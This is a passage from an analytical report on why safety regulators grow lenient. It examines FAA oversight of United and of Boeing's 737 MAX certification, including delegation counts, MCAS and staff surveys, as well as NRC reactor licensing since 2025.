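The FAA also did some inspections remotely. Its policy was to postpone any inspection that staff could not do on site, but inspectors told the auditors that their managers had instructed them to go ahead virtually, according to *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires* (Yamat, 2026). The inspectors then marked some items as "not observable". That label is meant for cases such as checking a de-icing procedure in summer, according to Broderick's *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues*.

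Behm warned that the FAA's risk models, which help decide where inspectors go next, don't allow for the extra uncertainty of a virtual inspection. If a model treats a remote visit like an in-person one, an airline that inspectors barely saw could appear safer than it is and get fewer visits the following year. The agency's records would then suggest that the airline had earned lighter oversight, when the cause was a shortage of staff.

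The audit also shows how understaffing limits what inspectors know. Only two inspectors covered more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire in 2026. Some inspectors didn't know that they could request United's safety data. Others said that United either showed them parts of it in online meetings, without allowing photographs or screenshots, or let them read it at a company site under supervision. Even an alert inspector in that position depends on the airline to choose what to show.

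Behm told Congress that a change of managers at the office overseeing SkyWest, a regional airline, had also caused a loss of institutional knowledge and delayed the office's response to violations. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the office had failed for more than four years to resolve a problem with how SkyWest returned aircraft to service after maintenance. The new managers' fresh view of the airline evidently did not make up for the lost knowledge.

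This is good evidence of a capacity gap, but it doesn't show that United became less safe. The FAA had already examined the airline closely after several incidents in 2024, and said it found no significant safety issues. The auditors also didn't compare how many faults new and experienced inspectors found, so we can't tell from their report which effect of turnover is larger. For complex work, I expect lost knowledge to matter more until a newcomer has learned the job, and fresh attention to matter more after that.

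### Nuclear licensing since 2025

US reactor licensing is now a test of what happens when politicians order a safety regulator to move faster. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and at most one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep operating.

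The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order backs its deadlines by capping the fees the agency can recover, so a review that runs past the cap costs the agency money. The order also required the NRC to cut staff overall, though it allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. For designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, the NRC was to review only risks arising from the new use, not those the other department had addressed.

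The NRC has since become much faster. In September 2026 it approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). In November it issued a permit for four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas, its third advanced-reactor permit that year. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) quotes the chairman, Ho Nieh, saying the agency had kept to its 18-month schedule.

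The NRC has also changed its procedures. Under a rule from October, hearings on contested applications start while the staff are still reviewing the design, and most should finish in about a year. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that they often used to take several years. In November the NRC announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new designs and important safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Familiar designs, for which habituation would already make the first review weakest, may therefore lose a second review.

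The NRC's rule is more cautious than the order about designs that other departments have tested. It lets applicants cite an earlier authorisation as evidence, but they must explain how that authorisation satisfies the NRC's own requirements and address any differences in design, site or hazards. It is still unclear how much the staff will recheck in practice. The rule would not necessarily stop a reviewer with three months left from accepting the other department's conclusion without testing it.

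None of this proves that scrutiny has fallen. Part of the time saved may come from better tools. In *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, Graham (2026) reported that an NRC official credited AI with shortening reviews. Running a hearing alongside a technical review also saves months without removing any checks. However, the NRC expects many more applications, and in September 2026 GAO's *Nuclear Power* called for a better assessment of how many staff the NRC needs.

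Three permits are far too few for the kind of comparison that Carpenter's team made with drugs, and each plant still needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel. If reviewers at that stage find serious design problems that were already visible in the construction application, the number of those problems would roughly measure what the faster reviews missed. The count would be too low if the second group of reviewers had the same deadlines and relied on the first group's work.

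Habituation would be a poor explanation for a sudden change in scrutiny. The NRC had approved very few new reactors in the decades before the May 2025 order, so its staff had no long run of approvals to get used to. If scrutiny did fall for every applicant at once after the order, the order would be the most likely cause.

### Separating these effects from habituation

An agency that recorded the hours, dates and people involved in each review could test most of these explanations against habituation.

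| Cause of leniency | Why it can pass for habituation | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per file | Hours may shrink as staff gain experience or the caseload grows | Scrutiny drops when hours are cut and recovers when they are restored, with the same reviewer and company |
| Fatigue | Busier schedules lower the yearly average | The first review of the day stays as strict as ever |
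| Deadlines | A growing caseload pushes more decisions into the final weeks | Files that reviewers finish early show no decline |
| Hope of a job | Leniency may grow as an employee prepares to leave | It follows the industry's hiring and extends to companies the reviewer hardly knows |
| Defending past decisions | Every approval adds to what the official has to defend | A successor reopens old decisions but is no stricter with new designs |
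| Lost knowledge | Scrutiny falls year by year as experts retire | Newcomers find fewer faults, especially in complex systems |

The obvious method is to compare reviews with the same hours and the same time left before a deadline, but whose reviewers had already approved different numbers of the company's submissions. If reviewers with more prior approvals found fewer planted defects, habituation would be a serious candidate explanation.

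This comparison could still miss institutional habituation. Suppose an agency allows 40 hours for each review, sees no accidents for ten years, and therefore cuts the allowance to 20. Reviewers now miss more, but a researcher who compares only reviews of equal length will find that past approvals make no difference. To detect the habituation, the researcher would also have to study how the agency sets its budgets and staffing, and whether managers who cut them had any evidence of quality beyond the absence of accidents.

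## The FAA and Boeing up to the 737 MAX crashes

Private engineers have approved parts of Boeing's aircraft on the government's behalf since the 1950s. Over that time, lawmakers and officials could have loosened the rules on delegation, or the FAA could have kept less and less of each project for its own staff. Either change would have increased deference, but records of single inspections wouldn't show it. The 737 MAX is a good case for examining both because, after its two crashes, Congress, the Transportation Department and foreign regulators investigated how the FAA had approved it.

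### Eighty years of delegation law

The US government appointed its first private engineering representatives, manufacturing inspectors and pilot examiners after Congress passed a law in 1938, according to the Special Committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process. Congress clarified the power to appoint them in 1950, partly because it thought the regulator needed private expertise to keep up with a growing industry, so this concern is older than the FAA. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 let the new agency appoint many kinds of private designee, and the regulation governing them followed in 1962.

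Boeing took up each form of delegation as it appeared. Individual designees on its payroll worked on the 707 in the 1950s, and in the early 2000s it used forms of company-wide delegation that preceded today's to help certify the 777-300ER. The FAA wrote the current rule, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005 at Congress's direction. Boeing switched to an ODA in 2009 and has since used it for the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X. A company with an ODA appoints the members of its own unit under FAA oversight.

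When Congress questioned delegation in 1973, the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, said the safety problems the board had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from the idea itself. Congress later pushed for more delegation in the FAA reauthorization acts of 2012 and 2018, and the 2018 act called for progress towards "full utilization" of it.

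For eighty years, the law has mostly moved in one direction, and the FAA has tended to defend each step with much the same argument it used in 2005. This is a kind of drift, but legislators and officials decided on it openly. The statutes can't show whether reviewers also became less careful.

### How much of the 737 MAX the FAA delegated

Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX 8, and the FAA approved it on 8 March 2017. During that time, the FAA and Boeing divided the work into certification plans. Each plan set out how Boeing would show that one part of the design met the rules, and whether FAA staff or Boeing's unit would check this.

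The Special Committee counted 93 plans, of which the FAA first kept 58 for its own staff and left 35 to Boeing's unit. The FAA also initially kept 67 of the 129 flight-test plans. It delegated more as the project went on, because its risk analysis changed and because, in the committee's words, it "grew more comfortable" with the design and the testing.

According to a second count, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

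| Count | What it measures | Share delegated to Boeing's unit |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 93 | Certification plans at the first division of work, as the Special Committee counted them | 38% |
| 28 of 87 | Certification plans in 2013 | 32% |
| 79 of 91 | Certification plans by November 2016 | 87% |
| 62 of 129 | Flight-test plans at the first division of work | 48% |

The first two rows both describe the early part of the project and show the FAA keeping nearly the same number of plans, 58 in one and 59 in the other. They differ mainly in the number of delegated plans, perhaps because Boeing was still adding, merging or splitting plans. The Special Committee gave no final count to compare with the 79. In the second count, the number of plans the FAA kept fell from 59 to 12 in about three years.

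Accounts of the MAX also often quote figures of 94 and 96 per cent. These seem to describe the share of certification tasks that Boeing's unit carried out across the company's projects, which would include a great deal of routine work. They don't match either plan count at any stage (96 per cent of 91 plans would be 87), and they aren't a reliable measure of how much of the MAX's certification the FAA left to Boeing.

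These figures don't measure scrutiny, and a plan for a minor cabin change counts as much as one for the flight controls. The rise during the project isn't good evidence of growing laxity either, because an agency can reasonably keep the doubtful items at the start of a large project and release them as it gets answers.

Showing that the FAA had become more deferential over the decades would require the same count for earlier Boeing aircraft at the same stage. The closest evidence is the 1989 review of the 747-400 that Downer cites, but its high figures cover only test plans for advanced computer systems, not certification plans. Still, they make it hard to believe that the FAA checked nearly everything itself until Boeing got its ODA in 2009.

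### A certificate from 1967

Boeing had considered replacing the 737 with an entirely new aircraft. But in 2011 American Airlines was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, whose new A320neo burned up to 15 per cent less fuel, and Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. That choice allowed it to apply for an amended type certificate. The FAA had certified the first 737 in December 1967. By early 2020 it had amended the certificate 13 times, with the twelfth amendment covering the MAX 8 and the thirteenth, in February 2018, covering the MAX 9.

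The FAA first had to decide whether the changes in Boeing's application were so extensive that it would need to recheck practically the whole aircraft, in which case Boeing would have needed a new certificate. It concluded that they weren't. It then had to decide which edition of the safety rules each part must meet. Unchanged parts can stay under the rules that applied when the FAA first certified them, and for the 737 some of those rules date from 1967. Under the changed product rule, parts affected by a significant change must meet current rules, unless doing so would add little safety or be impractical.

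Boeing used the last of these exceptions for the system that alerts pilots to faults. Airliners newly certified since 1982 have commonly had a central display that lists faults and helps pilots prioritize them, but the 737 had none. In June 2012, a Boeing employee warned in an internal presentation that the existing alerts would not meet the current rule, and that complying would add cost, delay and pilot training. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

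The employee proposed arguing that compliance was impractical, with finance staff helping on "how to structure our cost story". The plan also called for Boeing's own FAA designees to support the proposal. Based on recent programmes, the employee thought the regulators might agree, and the FAA did. Some experts believe a modern alerting system could have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

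An amended certificate also affects how large a change looks. In its 2012 paper on the differences between the MAX and its predecessor, Boeing listed 201 significant changes, 13 of them to the flight controls. It briefly mentioned the new flight-control software that later featured in both crashes as one of several software changes. A shorter list of 12 changes, which the Special Committee reproduced, put the software under the heading "system revisions". A reviewer working down either list had little reason to stop at the software, although nobody had hidden its existence from the FAA.

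A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities later examined how the FAA had applied the changed product rule. According to the House committee, the panel found that the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked well for separate changes but dealt poorly with how changes add up, interact with older systems and affect pilots. Applicants did not have to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft.

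The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new certificate would have meant more scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and the experts consistently said no. Many of them worked for the FAA or the industry, but their argument was reasonable. Much of the extra effort would have gone into parts that had not changed and had flown safely for years, and the FAA had to review the new software either way. Their answer is less convincing for the aircraft as a whole, because Boeing could not have used the changed product rule to keep the old alerts under a new certificate.

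### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher on the wing. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail. Boeing meant MCAS to act only in manual flight and only at an unusually high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

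The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in ordinary flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it. On 29 October 2018 this happened more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

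Pilots could survive the fault if they recognised it. The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer, so the next crew lacked the most useful information.

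Boeing and the FAA had considered false activations of MCAS. They judged them less hazardous than a runaway stabilizer, a failure pilots already trained for, and expected the two to look alike in the cockpit. The rules did not require tests that combined a mechanical failure with a human mistake. The case for approving MCAS therefore depended on pilots quickly recognising a fault in a system that most of them had never heard of.

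### What Boeing knew and what it told the FAA

Boeing had evidence against that assumption from the first year of the project. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, its customers or pilots. Boeing said that it had no record of sharing the documents with the FAA and that no rule required it to.

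In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system, an older function of the 737's flight controls. The minutes recorded a fear that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's FAA designees agreed to the plan.

Training mattered to Boeing because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told House staff that avoiding simulator training was a design objective.

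The FAA knew that MCAS existed and reviewed it as part of the flight control system. According to the Special Committee, FAA pilots flew the aircraft with MCAS working and with it inoperative. Such tests show how the aircraft handles in each condition, but not what happens when MCAS acts on a false sensor reading.

The most important change came late, on 30 March 2016, when Teal and the programme's general manager approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

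The House committee found that Boeing did not then reassess MCAS or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG, 2020) later compiled a detailed timeline of the certification. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the timeline showed that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on changes to MCAS, including the large increase in the system's power to lower the nose.

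Some people at Boeing came close to finding the problem. In 2015 a designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a designee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activations. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the designee did not report them to the FAA. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that it probably wasn't, but that a pilot who fought the system could gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

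Teal told House staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the 2012 test had gone badly. If that is true, Boeing's senior engineer on the project could not have told the FAA the most important facts even if he had answered frankly. Boeing withholding information would then only partly explain what the FAA didn't know.

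In August 2017, after certification, Boeing found another fault. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. A designee agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. The safety rules did not require the alert, but the approved design did, so each of those aircraft departed from what the FAA had certified.

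What the FAA delegated is less clear. The Special Committee wrote that the FAA kept approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, through the end of the process, but also that the FAA delegated their certification after several years of design review. FAA staff probably did most of the review and then left the remaining findings to Boeing's unit. Either way, FAA engineers spent years responsible for the system that failed.

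### Was the process sound?

The House committee's Democratic staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. They called the oversight of the MAX grossly insufficient and blamed regulatory capture. Their investigation lasted 18 months and drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. They found four instances in which Boeing's designees failed to represent the FAA's interests, but acknowledged that not all of these broke FAA rules or guidance. They also cited surveys of staff and cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers.

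The Special Committee concluded that the FAA had followed its process and had chosen an appropriate level of involvement for each plan. It considered delegation effective, noted that Congress had repeatedly endorsed it, and warned that dismantling it could make flying less safe. But it thought that some assumptions about pilots were out of date, that communication had been fragmented, and that nobody had been required to present a safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

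The Special Committee worked for six months and did not investigate the accidents or evaluate the technology. It was in a good position to judge whether the FAA had used its procedures correctly, but not whether FAA engineers should have noticed that MCAS was dangerous. House staff had far more internal evidence about Boeing, but they were writing for one political party and chose which emails to quote.

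The committee's two senior Republicans on aviation and the House staff hardly disagree on procedure. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, the Republicans said that the FAA had followed the process of the time, relying on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. The House staff noted that Boeing and the FAA both called the aircraft compliant, and argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules themselves were at fault. This seems right, because an agency can complete every required step and still have little chance of finding a defect if the steps don't lead anyone to look for it.

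The Department of Transportation OIG's final report, from 2021, falls between these two positions. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had contributed to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, placed the missed opportunities in 2015 and 2016, when the FAA was handing over more of the work.

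The inspector general also found that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were independent enough, and that the FAA had not yet begun to base its oversight of ODAs on risk. The Special Committee had endorsed a recommendation that the FAA do this, and had traced the recommendation partly to inspector general reports from 2011 and 2015.

The failure to catch the danger in MCAS is nevertheless hard to blame on delegation alone. The FAA delegated most of its certification plans to Boeing during the project, but it kept reviewing the flight controls itself for years. If its engineers could miss the danger in a system they were reviewing themselves, keeping more plans might not have helped unless they had also received better information or asked harder questions.

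### Testing the explanations

Orders from Congress explain why the FAA had a large delegation programme, but they explain little about the MAX in particular. The 2018 act came the year after the FAA certified the aircraft. The 2012 act came in the year Boeing applied, but it evidently left the FAA plenty of room to decide how much to delegate, since the agency still kept about two-thirds of the plans for itself in 2013.

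Capture has better support. Boeing planned how to win the exception for its cockpit alerts and got it. But the rules allowed Boeing to ask, and Carpenter and Moss's standard requires evidence that the FAA acted against the public interest when it agreed. The cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts are stronger evidence of capture, although the clearest of them concerns lightning protection on the 787. Capture could explain why FAA staff didn't press Boeing harder about MCAS, but it can't explain why they didn't know about test results that Boeing had kept to itself.

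The capacity gap fits the late stages of the project better than the beginning. In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office still struggled to balance certification work with overseeing the ODA. Time may well have been short on the MAX, since the FAA accepted the detailed certification plans in November 2016 and issued the certificate only four months later. But an agency that defers because it doesn't understand a design should delegate most when the design is new. The FAA instead kept most of the plans at first and delegated them as it learned more about the aircraft, the reverse of what Downer described on the 747-400.

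Habituation and earned trust would both predict growing comfort followed by growing delegation, but the 787's history fits neither explanation well. Boeing had used its ODA on that aircraft too, and in January 2013 regulators grounded it worldwide after two battery fire incidents. According to the House committee, the NTSB reported in November 2014 that FAA oversight had been inadequate, that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions, and that both the FAA and Boeing's designees had failed to identify critical deficiencies. The FAA therefore had not seen a long run of approvals without visible harm, and Boeing's recent record gave the agency a reason to delegate less. Instead, the delegated share of the MAX's plans rose from about a third to 87 per cent.

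Habituation could still explain this if the FAA kept unusually many plans in 2013 because of the battery incidents, then relaxed as the alarm faded. An accident should make a habituated regulator temporarily stricter. Counts from earlier projects would show whether keeping 59 of 87 plans was unusual.

The way people treated MCAS is better evidence of habituation, or something like it. The Special Committee described MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, which had flown safely on the 737-800, and pointed to 200 million flight hours of safe operation. But those hours came from aircraft without MCAS, so while they are strong evidence about the old function, they are very little evidence about software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one bad reading. The long safe record seems to have made a new danger look familiar, much as habituation spreads to similar stimuli.

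Earned trust could produce the same error if reviewers sincerely overestimated how much they could learn from the old record, and so could normalization of deviance. Reviewers assessed each new 737 against the one before it, and Boeing expected its success with earlier exceptions to continue. But unlike at NASA, reviewers compared the aircraft with its predecessor because the changed product rule called for it, so a newcomer to the FAA who followed the rule would have made the same comparison.

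The MAX's safety record after approval could easily have misled people too. The plane carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash. After the accidents, analysts searched flight data and found no case of a runaway stabilizer on a MAX in the United States. An airline or regulator that judged the design by those flights would have concluded it was safe.

A sixth explanation is concealment, where the regulator misses a defect because the company withholds the information needed to find it. In that case the number of earlier approvals shouldn't matter, and a fresh reviewer with plenty of time should do little better than a tired one. Failures should be most common where disclosure would cost the company most. MCAS fits this well, because a simulator requirement would have been expensive for Boeing. Concealment is also the best single explanation of why the FAA did not know about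 the 10-second test or understand how powerful the redesigned system had become.

It explains much less about the rest of the case. Boeing argued for the alerting exception openly, and the FAA could have handed over dozens of plans without anything being kept secret. The FAA also knew some of the relevant facts, including that MCAS moved the stabilizer, and it accepted the assumption that pilots would cope. The House committee faulted the agency for asking too few questions about pilot training and design, and for poor communication between the offices involved. A more suspicious regulator might have asked Boeing how long its own pilots took to respond.

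Delegation and concealment also made each other worse. At least four of Boeing's FAA designees knew about the 10-second result, and none reported it. The designees acted on the FAA's behalf but worked inside Boeing and had access to its documents, which should have made secrets harder to keep. An FAA employee would have had less reason to stay silent, but Boeing might not have shown that employee the documents.

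## What FAA engineers and Boeing's own designees said

Reviewers who have become habituated probably won't notice that they are checking less carefully, whereas those who go easy on a company because of pressure usually know it, and some object. Reviewers' complaints are therefore evidence against habituation, at least on the matters they complain about. Silence is harder to interpret, because contented, frightened and habituated reviewers may all say nothing.

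### The FAA's survey of its safety staff

In late 2019 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed all 7,147 people in the FAA's aviation safety organisation (AVS), and 1,814 (25 per cent) replied. In the certification service, which is part of AVS, 373 of 1,311 people (28 per cent) replied. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Records* contains the results and the wording of the survey statements.

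| Statement | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA appropriately delegates certification activities to organizations and individual designees external to FAA | 33% | 24% | 43% |
| AVS makes data-driven decisions about safety regardless of external pressures (e.g., industry, Congress) | 30% | 22% | 49% |
| Industry has an appropriate level of influence on AVS decisions about safety | 39% | 24% | 37% |
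| There are enough resources and manpower dedicated to safety | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| I feel comfortable reporting a safety concern/incident | 69% | 16% | 15% |

In the certification service, 54 per cent disagreed with the statement about delegation, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee also reported that 56 per cent of the service's staff saw too much outside influence on the agency, but that figure is MITRE's combined score for the first three statements in the table, not the share of staff who gave any particular answer.

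The written comments suggest that few of the people who disagreed that the FAA delegates appropriately wanted it to delegate more. MITRE asked what one thing would most strengthen the safety culture and got 966 answers. The most common topic was pressure from industry, lobbyists and politicians, and the second was giving inspectors more authority.

The low response rate is a bigger problem, because unhappy people may have been keener to reply. MITRE's margin of error of about 2 percentage points covers chance but not this bias. If all 373 respondents in the certification service answered the delegation question, about 200 of them disagreed. Even if everyone who ignored the survey was content, those 200 would still make up about 15 per cent of the service.

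More people complained about resources than about delegation, which supports the capacity gap as an explanation. An international review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and about 1,500 designees to supervise. Staff can notice both understaffing and pressure, so their unhappiness with delegation may reflect both.

Staff with at least ten years at the FAA had the least favourable opinions, and those with less than three years had the most favourable. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a long run of uneventful approvals had dulled people, in which case the veterans might have been the most content. MITRE notes that surveys typically find this pattern, and it also fits normalization of deviance, because veterans may remember a stricter standard while newcomers take the current one as normal.

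### Hindsight

MITRE ran the survey between 20 November and 9 December 2019, eight months after the second 737 MAX crash. The aircraft was still grounded and Congress was investigating. Staff who had thought little about delegation in 2016 could easily have come to believe they had always had doubts.

They were more positive about front-line managers, however. Across the organisation, 71 per cent of answers about front-line managers' support for safety were favourable. In the certification service the figure was 66 per cent, but only 41 per cent there agreed that senior managers led by example on safety. General gloom after the crashes would probably have lowered both of the service's figures, but the publicity was mostly about the FAA's leaders, so it could have produced some of the gap between them.

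The FAA called some employees' lack of confidence in management unacceptable, FlightGlobal reported. Later surveys had somewhat better response rates, 30 per cent in 2022 and 37 per cent in 2023, according to the National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets 70 per cent or more. FAA officials took the 2023 results to show that staff felt free to speak up without fear of retribution, but that leaders needed to explain their decisions better. In 2019, 34 per cent of respondents had said fear of retribution might stop people reporting safety concerns. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that fear had declined.

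None of these surveys has a baseline from before the crashes. Documents from that time are better evidence, because their authors could not have known what would happen.

### Objections from before the crashes

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing its staff published a written dissent from a planned reorganisation of the certification service. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes it at length. The unions wrote that the FAA's Boeing office was focused on meeting Boeing's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. They said the plan would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent and rely more on audits after approval, which they thought were unlikely to catch an unsafe design. They also wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company with a strong financial incentive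 always to judge its own compliance correctly.

The unions were also defending their members' work, so their forecast deserves some caution. But staff who no longer cared about their reviews would have had little reason to fight to keep them.

FAA specialists also objected to particular designs. When an engine breaks apart, debris can cut the rudder cable, and the pilots may lose control of the aircraft. In 2014 an FAA manager wrote that Boeing had not protected the MAX's rudder cable as the rules required. Boeing replied that changing the design was impractical and raised concerns about its resources and schedule. The FAA directorate responsible for airliners at first found this unacceptable, but in 2015 the agency drafted a paper that let Boeing try to show compliance without a design change.

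At least six FAA specialists refused to concur with the paper. House staff heard that this was virtually unprecedented. In January 2017 an internal review panel found that the FAA lacked enough information to decide that the cable complied, and that two design changes were in fact practical. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later, and in June the directorate upheld the paper.

The dispute over lightning protection moved much faster. Boeing had removed copper foil from part of the 787's wing, and FAA specialists believed the new design didn't adequately protect the fuel tanks from ignition. The FAA's Boeing office formally rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and on 1 March FAA managers accepted its position. Boeing had reportedly built about 40 aircraft with the change before the FAA approved it.

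The accounts of both disputes come from a letter to the FAA by two senior House Democrats, who acknowledged that the agency might have reasonable explanations. Specialists can be too cautious, and somebody has to settle disagreements. One participant in MITRE's interviews and focus groups thought only 10 to 20 per cent of safety complaints had "fire behind the smoke".

A specialist seems to have been right about the fire risk of the 787's battery. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the committee's Democratic staff, collects accounts from seven named people, including three current or former FAA engineers. One of them, Michael Collins, said that a colleague had warned FAA managers of a catastrophic fire if the 787's lithium-ion battery had no fireproof enclosure. After the FAA grounded the aircraft in 2013, it required a steel box vented to the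 outside, which Collins said the colleague had originally proposed. Whistleblowers are more likely to recall warnings that came true, so this case doesn't show how often FAA engineers were right.

In all three cases, FAA engineers had found what they considered a serious problem. If they were right, the agency failed because it was unwilling to act on their findings, not because its engineers had missed the problem. Replacing those engineers with newcomers would not have made the agency more willing to act.

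These disputes tell us less about routine work. Even a habituated reviewer should pay attention when something looks new, and the engineers were objecting to a larger engine, a missing layer of foil and an unusual battery. They raised no comparable objection to MCAS, which looked like part of an older system. Habituation would predict this contrast, but concealment explains it at least as well.

Overruling specialists may also reduce scrutiny later. In MITRE's survey, the most common reason given for why people didn't report safety concerns was the belief that nobody would address them, which 49 per cent named. One participant asked, "My expertise is not needed; why am I here?" Engineers who expect to lose every argument may stop looking for problems. An outsider could mistake this for habituation, but the engineers could explain why they had stopped.

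### Boeing's designees

Boeing surveyed its designees about undue pressure in November 2016, when the FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to them. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In its list of findings, the committee described the 39 per cent as having "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than saying they perceived potential pressure.

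Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, and Keith Leverkuhn, its general manager, told House staff they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue. The designees who reported no pressure may have agreed with them, or may have come to see some pressure as part of the job.

Some designees also worried about how well the FAA understood their work. In a February 2016 email, one wrote that some Boeing groups described their test plans in great detail while others gave none. The designee had no confidence that the FAA understood what it was accepting or rejecting, and called the situation a "crisis in confidence".

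The designees had fewer chances to raise such doubts than the individual designees of earlier years, who had dealt with the FAA directly. Under the ODA, most designees communicated with the FAA's technical experts through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions the experts had to answer. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees once knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, but that this check was gone.

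This helps explain why designees who questioned MCAS spoke to colleagues and not to the FAA. Pressure may be part of the reason, but they also had no specific duty to report such concerns, and some accepted their colleagues' reassurances. Habituation can't explain why they didn't tell the FAA, because they had noticed a possible danger.

The problem extended beyond Boeing. Richard Kucera, a former engineer at GE Aviation, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also being responsible for getting them ready to pass. Someone in that position has a conflict of interest from the first test, regardless of any record of past approvals.

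A later expert panel, which Congress created after the crashes, had much more evidence from inside Boeing. Over almost a year it interviewed 250 employees at six plants, from executives to assembly workers. It also reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and thousands of survey responses. The Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025) records an April 2024 hearing on the panel's findings. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, said the panel had found that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that interference with the unit's work continued.

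Cantwell also said that employees across Boeing did not thoroughly understand its safety management procedures. That suggests concerns may go unaddressed for the simpler reason that employees don't know what to do with them. The panel agreed on its report without dissent, and in September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

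### What managers considered normal

Engineers can keep objecting while their managers gradually accept more risk. In MITRE's survey, 43 per cent of non-managers' answers about outside influence were unfavourable, compared with 37 per cent for middle managers and 25 per cent for senior managers. The figure for senior managers comes from only 26 respondents.

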